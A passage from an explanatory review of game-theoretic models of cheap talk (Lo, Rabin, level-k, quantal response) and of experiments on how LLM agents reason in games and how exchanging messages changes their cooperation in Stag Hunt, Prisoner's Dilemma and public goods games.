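This assumption can lead to less disclosure. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two jobs needs doing. The employer can hire her for a specific job or as a manager who chooses the job herself. Sally gets 3 as a manager, 2 in the right job and 1 in the wrong one, while the employer gets 3, 5 and −2 in the same cases. If Sally reveals which job is needed, the employer gives her that job instead of making her a manager. If she reveals nothing, hiring her for a specific job is worth only 1.5 on average to the employer, so it makes her a manager.

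There is an equilibrium in which Sally reveals the answer, but it requires the employer to interpret anything she might say, even "I won't tell you", as naming one of the jobs. Farrell and Rabin call this "ludicrous" among people who share a language. If Sally refused to answer, the employer would understand that she was refusing.

Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, builds agreed meaning into the elimination procedure itself. Only one player speaks, and everyone knows that the listener will either ignore messages or take them literally, but will never reverse them. Lo then removes *weakly dominated* strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. With the two coding agents and their date formats, where A speaks and B listens, it works like this:

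1. If A plans to use B's format, it wants B to use that format too, so announcing its own format can only do harm. The same holds the other way round, which leaves A with only honest announcements.
2. Since A's announcements are honest, B does at least as well by following them as by ignoring them, and sometimes better. B follows them.
3. A knows this, announces its own format, and gets 2 while B gets 1.

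The procedure stalls in the Stag Hunt. A hunter who plans to hunt hares still wants the listener to hunt stag, so the first round removes the message "hare" altogether. Every remaining speaker says "stag", the listener learns nothing from it, and all four outcomes survive. (Lo's own example is an investment game with the same structure.)

Lo proves both results for wider classes of games. If every message is self-committing and self-signalling, the speaker gets the payoff it would get if it moved first and the listener saw its move. If messages are self-committing but the speaker's preference about the listener's action never depends on its own plans, every rationalizable outcome survives. *A note on pre-play communication* (Sobel, 2017) gives other conditions under which a similar elimination favours the player who can talk.

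Lo's result supports Aumann's view that a self-committing message can't guarantee coordination unless it is also self-signalling. But Lo's theorem permits all four outcomes, so it doesn't predict that talk will fail. Charness's students mostly kept their word when they wrote the message before choosing, but the theorem would have been equally consistent with all of them lying.

Talk can also settle part of a disagreement. In another of Lo's games, a couple can stay at home, which is worth 1 to each, or go out to the opera or a club. If they both go out, the speaker gets 4 and the listener 2 if they end up in different places, and the payoffs are reversed if they end up in the same place. The speaker can credibly say that she is going out, but not where, and after she says so each of them gets at least 2.

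Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, studies long conversations in which both players speak. He rejects the claims that talk always leads to a Nash equilibrium and that, among equilibria, it always leads to an efficient one. Costa-Gomes, in *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication*, describes the model as using ideas close to rationalizability to find the least that players can expect from unlimited talk. Rabin's main result, the payoff guarantee that Farrell and Rabin cite, does, however, assume equilibrium. It guarantees each player at least the payoff from that player's worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is Pareto-efficient here if no other equilibrium is better for both players.

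How much this guarantees depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt, only the stag equilibrium is efficient, so each hunter gets 9, the highest possible payoff. Each coding agent gets at least 1, which is more than it would get in the mixed equilibrium without talk. In Chicken, a driver's worst efficient equilibrium is the one in which it swerves and the other doesn't, so it is guaranteed only 2. That guarantee is little help in predicting what the driver will do.

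### Telling the truth about preferences

Coding agents that work for the same team may tell each other what they want. *Distributed iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies* (Witzel, Apt and Zvesper, 2018) studies players who at first know only their own preferences and can share them within fixed groups. Each message lets the players who receive it rule out more actions. The model assumes that players cannot lie, so their messages are not cheap talk.

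In one of their examples, who talks to whom matters as much as what they say. Adapted to software versions, the example has three agents. Agent 1 prefers the new version whatever the others do, agent 2 wants to match agent 1, and agent 3 wants to match agent 2. If all three share their preferences in a group chat, they all choose the new version. If each pair talks separately instead, agent 3 still learns that agent 1 will choose the new version and that agent 2 wants to match agent 1. But it doesn't know that agent 2 has heard about agent 1's preference, so it can't rule out that agent 2 will choose the old version.

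All three agents have heard the same facts in both cases. Only the group chat also tells them what the others have heard.

### Level-k reasoning

Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, think rationalizability is too weak in some games and too strong in others. Their example of the second problem is a game where one player chooses between a safe 10 and a risk that pays 11 if the partner cooperates and 0 if not. Whatever the first player does, the partner earns 1 more by cooperating, so rationalizability predicts that the first player takes the risk. But this is sensible only if the chance of cooperation is above 10/11, or about 91%. Many people would want some reassurance before risking a sure 10 to gain 1 more. A message from the partner could provide that reassurance, which would be unnecessary if everyone were certain that everyone else was rational.

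Their alternative is *level-k reasoning*, in which each player thinks a fixed number of steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Level 0 may describe only what level-1 players assume about others, not how anyone actually plays.

Without communication, this model predicts that hunters will hunt hares. A level-1 hunter thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner will hunt stag. Hunting stag is worth the risk only if that chance is at least 7/8, so the level-1 hunter hunts hares. A level-2 hunter expects a level-1 partner to hunt hares and does the same, as do hunters at every higher level.

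To add messages, Ellingsen and Östling assume that players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. This preference only breaks ties, and any gain from a lie outweighs it. If one hunter speaks, the model gives the following behaviour:

| | As speaker | As listener |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | Picks at random and says so truthfully | Picks at random |
| **Level 1** | Says "hare" and hunts hares | Believes the message |
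| **Level 2 and above** | Says "stag" and hunts stag | Believes the message |

A level-0 speaker doesn't understand the payoffs, so it has no reason to lie. A level-1 listener therefore believes what it hears. A level-1 speaker thinks the listener chooses at random, so it hunts hares for the same reason as before. It also thinks its message will have no effect, so the tie-breaking rule makes it say "hare".

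A level-2 speaker expects to be believed. Like the speaker in Farrell's reply to Aumann, it does best by saying "stag" and then hunting stag. A level-2 listener expects to hear "hare" from a level-1 speaker. If it hears "stag" instead, it concludes that the speaker must be an honest level-0 player, so it hunts stag. Higher levels behave the same way.

So if nobody is really at level 0, the outcome depends only on the speaker's level. Both players hunt hares if the speaker is at level 1, and stag otherwise.

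If both hunters send messages at once, a level-1 player plans to do whatever the other announces. It doesn't know what that will be, so it announces at random. Players at level 2 and above say "stag" and hunt it whatever they hear. Two level-1 players are equally likely to reach any of the four outcomes and earn 6 each on average, while players in every other pair earn 9 each. If a share *p* of players is at level 1, the average payoff is 9 − 3*p*² when both speak and 9 − 2*p* when only one speaks. Two-way talk is therefore better if fewer than two thirds of players are at level 1.

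The model explains why Charness's students did so well when they wrote their messages first. It does not explain why many chose hares first and then announced stag, since no level in the table does that. The model also predicts that if two players at level 1 or above both announce stag, both will hunt it, but players in the experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton often did not. Neither experiment is a perfect test of the model, because both ran for several rounds and the model describes people who are new to a game.

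### Where talk helps and where it hurts

In the symmetric two-action games that Ellingsen and Östling study, one-way talk raises average payoffs in Stag Hunts where the better equilibrium is also the riskier one. It also raises them in the Battle of the Sexes, where the listener gives way, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In two-player games where both players agree on the best outcome, they always reach it if both reason at level 2 or above and at least one can speak.

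In Chicken, talking can instead lower the average payoff. With the same payoffs as before, a level-1 driver swerves, since swerving averages 4 against a random opponent and going straight averages 3.5. Level 2 goes straight and level 3 swerves. One-way talk always gets such players to an equilibrium in which exactly one driver swerves, for an average of 4.5. In silence, two drivers who are each at level 1 or 3 both swerve and get 6 each. If everyone is at level 1, 2 or 3 and fewer than about 37% are at level 2, the drivers do better on average without talking.

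Two-way communication can make coordination worse even when the players want the same thing. If the best equilibrium is also the safest, two level-1 players who cannot communicate always reach it. When both can send messages, each announces an action at random and follows the other's announcement, so they fail to match half the time. In some larger games, players also use messages to deceive each other, and any form of communication makes coordination worse.

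These predictions depend on the preference for truth. Ellingsen and Östling find that without it, players in their model behave exactly as they would if they could not send messages. Like rationalizability, level-k reasoning needs an assumption about what words mean, which it builds into level 0.

### The case for level-k, and its cost

Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, argues that equilibrium beliefs can come from long experience of similar games or from careful reasoning about what others know. Players in a new situation lack this experience, and experiments suggest that people seldom reason this way except in very simple games. Rationalizability is easier to defend, but Crawford objects that it rules out too little behaviour in the games economists care about.

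Level-k reasoning lies between the two. A level-*k* player in a two-player game never chooses an action that the first *k* rounds of elimination would remove, but the model usually predicts one action where rationalizability may leave several. In the kettle game, a level-1 seller treats its rival's three prices as equally likely. It expects to earn 2.33 from charging $40, 4.33 from $35 and 4 from $30, so it charges $35. A level-2 seller expects its rival to charge $35, so it charges $30, as do sellers at all higher levels. The model therefore predicts that some sellers will depart from the equilibrium and charge $35.

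The drawback of level-k models is that someone has to estimate how many players are at each level. Crawford reports that most estimates put nearly everyone at levels 1 to 3, but vary with the setting. With one-way talk in the Stag Hunt, the predicted share of pairs who hunt stag is 1 minus the share of level-1 players, so a researcher who sets the level-1 share after seeing the results can match any rate from 0 to 100%.

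The date-format game has the same problem. Without messages, a level-1 agent uses its own format and a level-2 agent uses the other agent's. If the levels are equally common, the agents match half the time, compared with 44% in the mixed equilibrium. If two thirds of agents are at level 1, they match 44% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. People in experiments on such games tend to match more often than in the mixed equilibrium. Crawford counts this in favour of level-k, but the theory could have fitted either result by assuming a different mix of levels.

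An estimate from one game becomes useful when it predicts behaviour in another. *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?* (2018) reports an experiment on eight games with one-way messages. Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k in which players expect others to reason at a mixture of lower levels, together explained many but not all of the results. The behaviour of sophisticated speakers was especially hard to explain. Messages also changed people's beliefs and actions in games that can be solved by elimination alone, where a theory based on common belief in rationality predicts that messages have no effect.

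Most of these models also treat a message as a choice from a short list. Crawford cites experiments in which people coordinated on stag much more often when they could write freely, and says that almost no existing model can represent the difference. LLM agents usually write freely too. Estimates of people's levels also may not apply to them.

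## Do AI agents reason and choose as these theories assume?

To judge whether talking makes two agents cooperate, we first need to know how often they cooperate without talking, and why. In the experiments below, the agents send no messages and learn about each other only from past play. From the weakest assumption to the strongest, the theories assume that such agents avoid dominated actions, best respond to their own beliefs, reason about each other's reasoning, and reach an equilibrium.

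### Avoiding dominated actions

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three models that anyone can download and inspect. In 1,000 games, a model chose between actions A and B against an opponent that played A with a fixed probability. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. The model saw the payoffs and all past rounds, and had to answer with a single letter.

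With random payoffs, one of the model's two actions dominates the other in half of the games. These games account for more than half of the payoff that perfect play gains over random play, because mistakes lose less payoff on average when neither action dominates. A model that always avoided dominated actions and chose at random in the other games would therefore close more than half of the gap between random and perfect play. Llama closed only 34.4% of it, so it must have played dominated actions fairly often, unless it did worse than random in the other games.

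In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents can behave much more as these theories assume. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play the game for at least 200 rounds with the model's reasoning mode switched off. In one version, the copies had to learn the payoffs from noisy feedback, and the prompt told each to expect a cooperative opponent. Both copies still defected in every scored round of all 20 runs. This is weaker evidence that agents choose as the theories assume than defection in a single-round game would be, because cooperating now can lead to higher payoffs later in a repeated game.

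The widest comparison is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 38 games and 826,990 decisions. In one part, 16 mostly low-cost models played each other. In another, nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The models came to play alike in competitive games but differed in how much they cooperated, so a cooperation rate measured on one company's model may not apply to another's. Some small models also compete poorly, alternating between their actions even when one is dominated.

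### Acting on beliefs

To test whether a model best responds to its beliefs, a researcher has to know what it believes. Sobotka and colleagues asked the models directly and also trained a *linear probe*, a simple statistical model that estimates the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activity just before it answers. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the models' answers.

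In about 95% of games, a best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. The size of the loss is more informative than this percentage, which counts even the small average loss from giving the worse action a 1% chance. On a scale where tossing a coin scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama scored 34.4, while best responding to the probe's estimate would have scored about 97.5.

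However, the models may never have formed a belief in the ordinary sense. The opponent's probability of playing A is roughly the share of past rounds in which it played A, and a simple predictor given only the payoffs and the history did almost as well as the probe. Llama may also have had the information without using it. To test whether the information affects the models' choices, Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to represent a different opponent. The choices moved towards those the models would make against that opponent in about 70% of games, compared with 50% by chance. The information therefore affects the choice, but only weakly.

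Some of the loss came from the names of the actions. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was named A, but a much lower probability when it was named B. Listing B first made no difference, because the preference was for the letter, not the position.

The models also got worse at learning as the game went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would give. By round 10 the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models reacted too little to new evidence.

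These results depend on the prompt. In a separate test with two possible types of opponent, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time when the prompt gave only the payoff table for each type. It did worse when the prompt also listed the strategies the opponent might be using.

Newer models do better. GPT-5.4 mini would have had a higher expected payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but 28.1% of three-action games, if it had best responded to its own stated beliefs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, showed little preference for particular letters, and their learning deteriorated more slowly.

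### Reasoning about the other player's reasoning

Most familiar games are poor tests of how many steps ahead a player thinks. In the kettle game, sellers at level 2 and above all charge $30, so that price doesn't reveal which of these levels a seller is at. The answer may also be in a model's training data. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore introduces four games in which nearly every level up to 10 leads to a different action.

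In one of them, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, the maximum. The best response to that is 68, which earns 92, so level 1 asks for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In a five-player version, the answers run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and so on, so a model can't succeed just by subtracting the same number each time.

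Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. In some trials, they described the opponent's level to the model. In others, the model had to work out the level from only 30 of the opponent's past actions. The table gives the range across the four models when those actions contained little noise.

| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct when shown past actions |
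|---|---|---|
| **Asking for 50 to 70** | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| **Auction where losers also pay** | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| **Dividing a sum by making demands** | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| **Five-player ring** | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet has the lowest score in every row of the middle column. Above level 4, it usually played one level too low. Its written reasoning contained correct best responses, but it stopped a step early.

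When the models had to infer the opponent's level, they sometimes did so correctly but then chose the wrong action, even though they reasoned in writing. Against the most sophisticated opponent in the 50-to-70 game, the right request is 50. The models' stated beliefs about this opponent were almost exactly right, but they asked for 70, the level-0 choice, in 64 of 80 trials.

Accuracy was higher when a model's reasoning included what the opponent expected the model to do. Sonnet's accuracy was 40% in those trials and 19% in the rest. But those trials were only 6% of Sonnet's total, and they may have been easier.

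These tests measure how deeply a model can reason when the task requires it, but a forecaster needs to know how deeply it reasons by default. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2024 study by Kader and Lee, in which reasoning models played number-guessing games at a depth of about three steps, compared with fewer than two for people. If AI agents reasoned that deeply in the Stag Hunt, Ellingsen and Östling's model predicts that a single message would be enough for two of them to hunt stag.

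### Reaching equilibrium

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested whether Gemini Pro agents settle on a Nash equilibrium in two games when they can adjust their choices between rounds.

In the network game, agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity. Each receives a share proportional to its bid and pays what it bid. If two agents value the whole capacity at 2 each, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5, which leaves each with 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, they still split the capacity equally, but each is left with 0.9.

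The other is a Cournot game, in which each agent chooses a quantity and earns that quantity multiplied by the difference between 15 and the two agents' total. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose 5 and earn 25 each. If both choose 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but either could then earn about 31.6 by switching to 5.625, leaving the other with about 21.1. The agents therefore face the same temptation as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

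The prompt largely determined the result. Agents instructed to maximise only their current-round payoff played best responses and converged to the Nash equilibrium. Those instructed to maximise their total payoff over several rounds changed their actions slowly, and their final actions depended on their initial ones.

The agents cooperated when the prompt also explained how cooperation could help them. The prompt for the network game told agents to establish a "low-bid cooperation state", match low bids and punish high ones. In the Cournot game, both agents began with a quantity of 5. One dropped to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by round 5 both were at 3.75. Yao and colleagues then set one agent's quantity to 5.625, and the other raised its own to 5. When the researchers lowered the first agent's quantity to 2.5, the other went back to 3.75.

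Yao and colleagues attribute the cooperation to a concern for fairness, which the agents mentioned in their reasoning. But in the last round of another run, an agent abandoned cooperation and played its exact best response. An agent that valued equal shares for their own sake would have had no reason to do that. The agents may instead have followed the prompt's advice while later rounds still gave them a reason to cooperate, which explains the behaviour at least as well.

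The agents cooperated much less successfully in larger groups when they could see only the total quantity, and they behaved erratically even though an agent needs only the total to work out its best response. But the total doesn't show which agent stopped cooperating, so the others can't match or punish anyone in particular.

Yao and colleagues' agents knew when the game would end. In theory, both should choose 5 in the final round whatever happened in the round before, so they should also choose 5 in that round, and so on back to the first. Without a known final round, this argument fails, and cooperation can be part of an equilibrium.

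### A theorem about learning to reach equilibrium

Kang proves that under certain conditions, agents that keep playing the same game will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, without any special training. The game has no fixed end, and each agent sees all past actions. A strategy here is a rule for the whole repeated game, such as "cooperate, but if the other agent defects, defect for three rounds and then cooperate again".

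Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and its choices eventually become nearly best responses to those beliefs. Older theorems required exact best responses, which is unrealistic for a language model that picks its words partly at random. Kang instead assumes that the agent picks one guess about the other's rule at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each guess is, and best responds to that guess. The result for such agents depends on these further assumptions:

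- The agent has a finite list of rules that the other might be following, and the true rule is on it.
- Evidence eventually rules out every listed rule that would call for a different response from the true one.
- The agent carries out the plan it has chosen.
- The game is not one of a class that includes rock-paper-scissors, where no equilibrium exists without randomising.

The argument then has three steps:

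1. An agent that never ruled out the truth learns to predict what will actually happen. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this fact in a well-known theorem of 1993.
2. Acting on one guess costs little once the agent is nearly sure. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the guesses. With two guesses at 60% and 40%, the limit is 0.48. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02.
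3. Each agent therefore ends up nearly best responding to nearly correct predictions, which means that their play is close to some approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

Kang argues that two learners could settle down even though each is trying to predict the other's changing actions, because the way each learns from the past and chooses its next action does not change. This fixed procedure is the rule the other agent has to identify.

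But the first assumption is hard to meet if the opponent is also a learner, because the opponent's true rule is then its entire procedure for guessing and responding, and the agent's list must include that procedure. The lists in Kang's experiments contain only simple fixed rules. The decline in learning that Sobotka and colleagues found is also evidence against the assumption that real agents keep updating by Bayes' rule.

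Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent defection is an equilibrium, and so are many cooperative patterns if the players care enough about the future. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the agents take to reach one. In each run, play stays close to equilibrium after some round, but that could be round 50 or round 5 million.

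Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Battle of the Sexes and a market in which a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. Kang ran each setting 20 times and scored the runs on rounds 190 to 200. The plain model chose an action directly. A "predict, then act" version first predicted the opponent's next move. The full version guessed the rule the opponent was following, and a program then simulated several possible replies and chose the best.

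| Share of scored rounds that matched | Plain model | Predict, then act | Guess a rule, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any equilibrium's actions** | 100% in four games, 0% in the seller's market | 100% | 100% |
| **The cooperative pattern named in the prompt** | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| **The same pattern, with payoffs hidden** | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The test in the first row is lenient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it counts both mutual defection and mutual cooperation as successes. The test in the second row is harder, but the prompt described the cooperative pattern and told the agents to expect it, and a program did the planning. So the experiment shows that a model with this help can keep to a cooperative equilibrium that somebody else has chosen, but not that two unaided models would find one. Both players were also copies of the same model, and copies tend to behave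 alike.

### Wording, language and randomness

A textbook player would make the same choices if every payoff were ten times larger. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all now old models. Pairs of agents played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in English or Vietnamese, with the payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Cooperation varied with the size of the payoffs, and the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. The agents also defected more as the end approached.

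Changing the story around a game doesn't always change the results. Sobotka and colleagues recast their games as decisions by the head of a company and found the same weaknesses in how the models formed and updated their beliefs. But the smaller models became noticeably worse at inferring the opponent's strategy, perhaps because the story added irrelevant text.

Models can look more capable than they are when tested on familiar games. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2026 study by Nie and colleagues in which models did far worse on random payoff tables than on well-known games. They also cite a study by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing the standard strategy after a change in the payoffs moved the equilibrium. An agent that defects in the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore be remembering the answer, and could fail in a real market with the same structure.

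Some games also require players to randomise with particular odds. Sobotka and colleagues asked their three downloadable models for the equilibrium odds in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The models' answers were less accurate than a baseline that gave the same average odds for every game. Even a model that can state the correct odds may not follow them if it is biased towards the letter A. A random number generator would help only if the agent gave it the right odds. Kang's theorem excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, so it is no reassurance here.

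### Forecasting imperfect players

*Quantal response* models predict the choices of players who usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. They assume that the probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where exp is the exponential function and λ measures how strongly expected payoffs influence the player's choice. At λ = 0, every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best response.

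The hunter who thinks there is an 80% chance that the partner will hunt stag expects 7.8 points on average from hares and 7.2 from stag, so the hunter is exp(0.6λ) times as likely to choose hares as stag. At λ = 1 that ratio is 1.82, so the probability of choosing hares is 1.82/2.82, or 65%. At λ = 3 the probability is 86%, and at λ = 10 it is 99.8%. A best-response model would predict hares every time, and under it a 0.6-point mistake would be no more likely than a 6-point one.

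A language model samples each word using the same formula, with a score for each word in place of the expected payoff and 1 divided by the temperature in place of λ. But the word scores aren't payoffs, so a forecaster can't calculate λ from the temperature setting and has to estimate it from the agent's choices.

The formula also gives a baseline for cooperation without messages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns 1 + *p* more than cooperating if the other player cooperates with probability *p*. If both players follow the formula and have correct beliefs about each other, *p* must equal 1/(1 + exp(λ(1 + *p*))). This gives 23% cooperation at λ = 1 and about 4% at λ = 3. Agents that cooperate 23% of the time without messages may therefore be making mistakes. But mistakes of this kind can't explain 60% cooperation after talking, because the formula never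 gives the worse of two actions a probability above one half.

An estimate of λ depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so the formula predicts fewer mistakes when payoffs are larger. Zhang and Sarkar avoid this problem by rescaling payoffs to run from 0 to 1. They use the formula to generate the opponents' past actions, with λ set to 1, 3 or 10, but don't estimate λ for the language models.

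The formula doesn't allow for a preference for the letter A either, so a forecaster should shuffle the labels before estimating λ and check the estimate on games that weren't used to make it. λ also has to be estimated again for each new model, because a value fitted to Llama 3.1 answering with a single letter would probably predict too many mistakes from a model that reasons first.

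## How do messages change what AI agents do?

The simplest way to find out is to have the same agents play a game with and without messages. Madmoun and Lahlou did this in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, using a four-player Stag Hunt. Each player gets 10 if all four hunt stag, and a player who hunts hare always gets 3. The agents were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all 2024 models. When messages were allowed, each agent broadcast one word before choosing.

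When one copy of each model played a stag hunt without communicating, none of them ever hunted stag. When they could talk, they cooperated 48.3% of the time according to the proceedings abstract of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, but 96.7% of the time according to El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, who cite the same experiment in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*.

The higher figure is almost certainly right. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested groups made up of two pairs of related models. With messages, these agents averaged 30 points over three rounds, the maximum, so every agent must have hunted stag every time. Yet the results table lists their cooperation rate as 50.0%. Both rates with messages appear to be half the true ones, perhaps because the count treated each agent's message as a second, uncooperative choice.

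Level-k reasoning predicts the result when there are no messages. A level-1 agent assumes that the others choose at random, so it sees a 1/8 chance that all three others will hunt stag. Hunting stag is then worth 1.25 on average, compared with 3 for hare. Nash equilibrium and rationality alone each allow both stag and hare, with or without messages. The message "stag" is easy to believe in this game because a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. The most successful groups used the word often, and it made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds.

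Part of the effect may come from the prompt, which told the talking agents to send a message that would "help you coordinate with others". The silent agents got no such encouragement.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried messages in a public goods game. Each of four agents gets 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to put into a pot, which the software multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to its owner, so an agent earns most in a single round by contributing nothing, whatever the others contribute. Agents can then punish another agent by paying 1 token to take 3 from it. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

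That fall may only reflect a difference in the number of rounds played. In a second version, with a multiplier of 4, the talking agents contributed everything. Without punishment, ten rounds of full contribution would earn each agent 800, but the reported average is 480, exactly what six rounds would give. If the talking agents also played six rounds in the first version, and the silent ones played ten, then messages raised the payoff per round from 18.4 to about 21.3. The full contributions in the second version don't contradict either theory, because each contributed token returns exactly 1 to its owner, so contributing doesn't change an agent's own payoff.

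### Agents that alternate for no reason

Lorè and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with smaller models: Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3, in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of copies of the same model played one of four games for ten rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. In half of the pairs, each agent wrote one sentence to the other before every round. Each game had six settings, and the study ran 100 pairs for each combination of model, game, setting and messaging condition, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

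In the experiments, messages made agents less likely to change their action from one round to the next, cutting the average switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Switching fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and rose significantly in five. In all five, the game was described as a social or team interaction.

Random mistakes of the kind in the quantal response model can't produce the 63.8% switching rate. An agent that picks A with the same probability *p* in every round switches with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 50%. Qwen and Granite were alternating between A and B. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched after every round.

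They did this even in a game called Harmony, which has no dilemma in it. These are one agent's payoffs:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 5 | 3 |
| **Agent plays B** | 1 | 0 |

Playing A is better than playing B by 4 if the partner plays A and by 3 if the partner plays B. B is therefore strictly dominated, and no belief about the partner's current move can justify it. Yet both agents alternated throughout in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs and 498 of 600 Granite pairs.

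Influencing the partner's later moves can't justify the points an agent gives up by alternating. Over ten rounds, always playing A earns at least 30 points however the partner reacts, while alternating earns at most 30. The two plans can't tie, because alternating earns 30 only if the partner starts with A, and always playing A would then earn at least 32. Alternating is therefore a dominated plan for the whole game, and these agents failed a minimal test of rationality by choosing it.

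Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to avoid repeating the last action they wrote. They didn't vary how the prompt presents earlier rounds to test this. If the suggestion is right, messages may have worked mainly by interrupting this text-generation habit, an effect that no theory of cheap talk describes.

The results for each model point the same way:

| | Switching, all games | Stag choices in the Stag Hunt | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
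|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen** | 94% → 11% | 48% → 92% | 44% → 91% |
| **Granite** | 92% → 18% | 57% → 86% | 48% → 76% |
| **Gemma** | 32% → 17% | 91% → 92% | 72% → 82% |
| **Falcon** | 37% → 29% | 87% → 86% | 70% → 80% |

Messages changed behaviour most in the two models that alternated. In the Stag Hunt, messages made almost no difference to Gemma and Falcon, which chose stag about nine times out of ten even without them.

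Hunting stag is also much safer in this Stag Hunt than in Aumann's. Two stag hunters get 5 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and 1 otherwise. Stag is the better choice if the partner hunts stag with a probability above 1/3, compared with 7/8 in Aumann's version. A hare hunter still gains by claiming to hunt stag, so the message isn't self-signalling, but a listener who ignored it could still sensibly hunt stag.

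Ellingsen and Östling's model predicts that in a stag hunt like this one, level-1 players always hunt stag when they can't talk, but choose different actions half the time when both can send messages. In the experiment, letting agents talk reduced mismatches from about 30% of rounds to 13%. Either few of these agents reason at level 1, or the model is wrong about them.

The cooperative action was labelled A in all four games, so the experiment can't distinguish a greater willingness to cooperate from a preference for the letter A, which Sobotka and colleagues found in Llama.

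### Which part of a message has the effect?

Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the text shown just before the agent's choice. They then used the probability the model gave to each action to calculate how often it would be expected to switch. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of text lowered that rate, compared with no text. Negative numbers mean more switching.

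| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The partner's real message** | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| **The agent's own message, labelled as the partner's** | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Irrelevant text** | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| **Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's** | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The irrelevant text was a list of facts beginning "The sky is blue". It had as much effect on Falcon as a real message did, and more than half as much on Qwen. In game theory, a message matters because it is evidence about what the other player will do. These facts contain no such evidence, and neither does the agent's own sentence with a false label.

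The meaning of the messages still affected the agents, though. All four models switched more when the partner appeared to reply with a list of irrelevant facts than when it sent a real message, and for Qwen the difference was 21 points.

An agent can switch actions between rounds by chance or because its policy (its probability of choosing each action) has changed, and the researchers separated these two causes. If an agent plays A with probability 0.9 in two successive rounds, it switches 18% of the time by chance alone. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, it switches 82% of the time, mostly because its policy changed. Irrelevant text mainly made Qwen more decisive within a round. Real messages did that too, but also kept its policy steadier from one round to the next.

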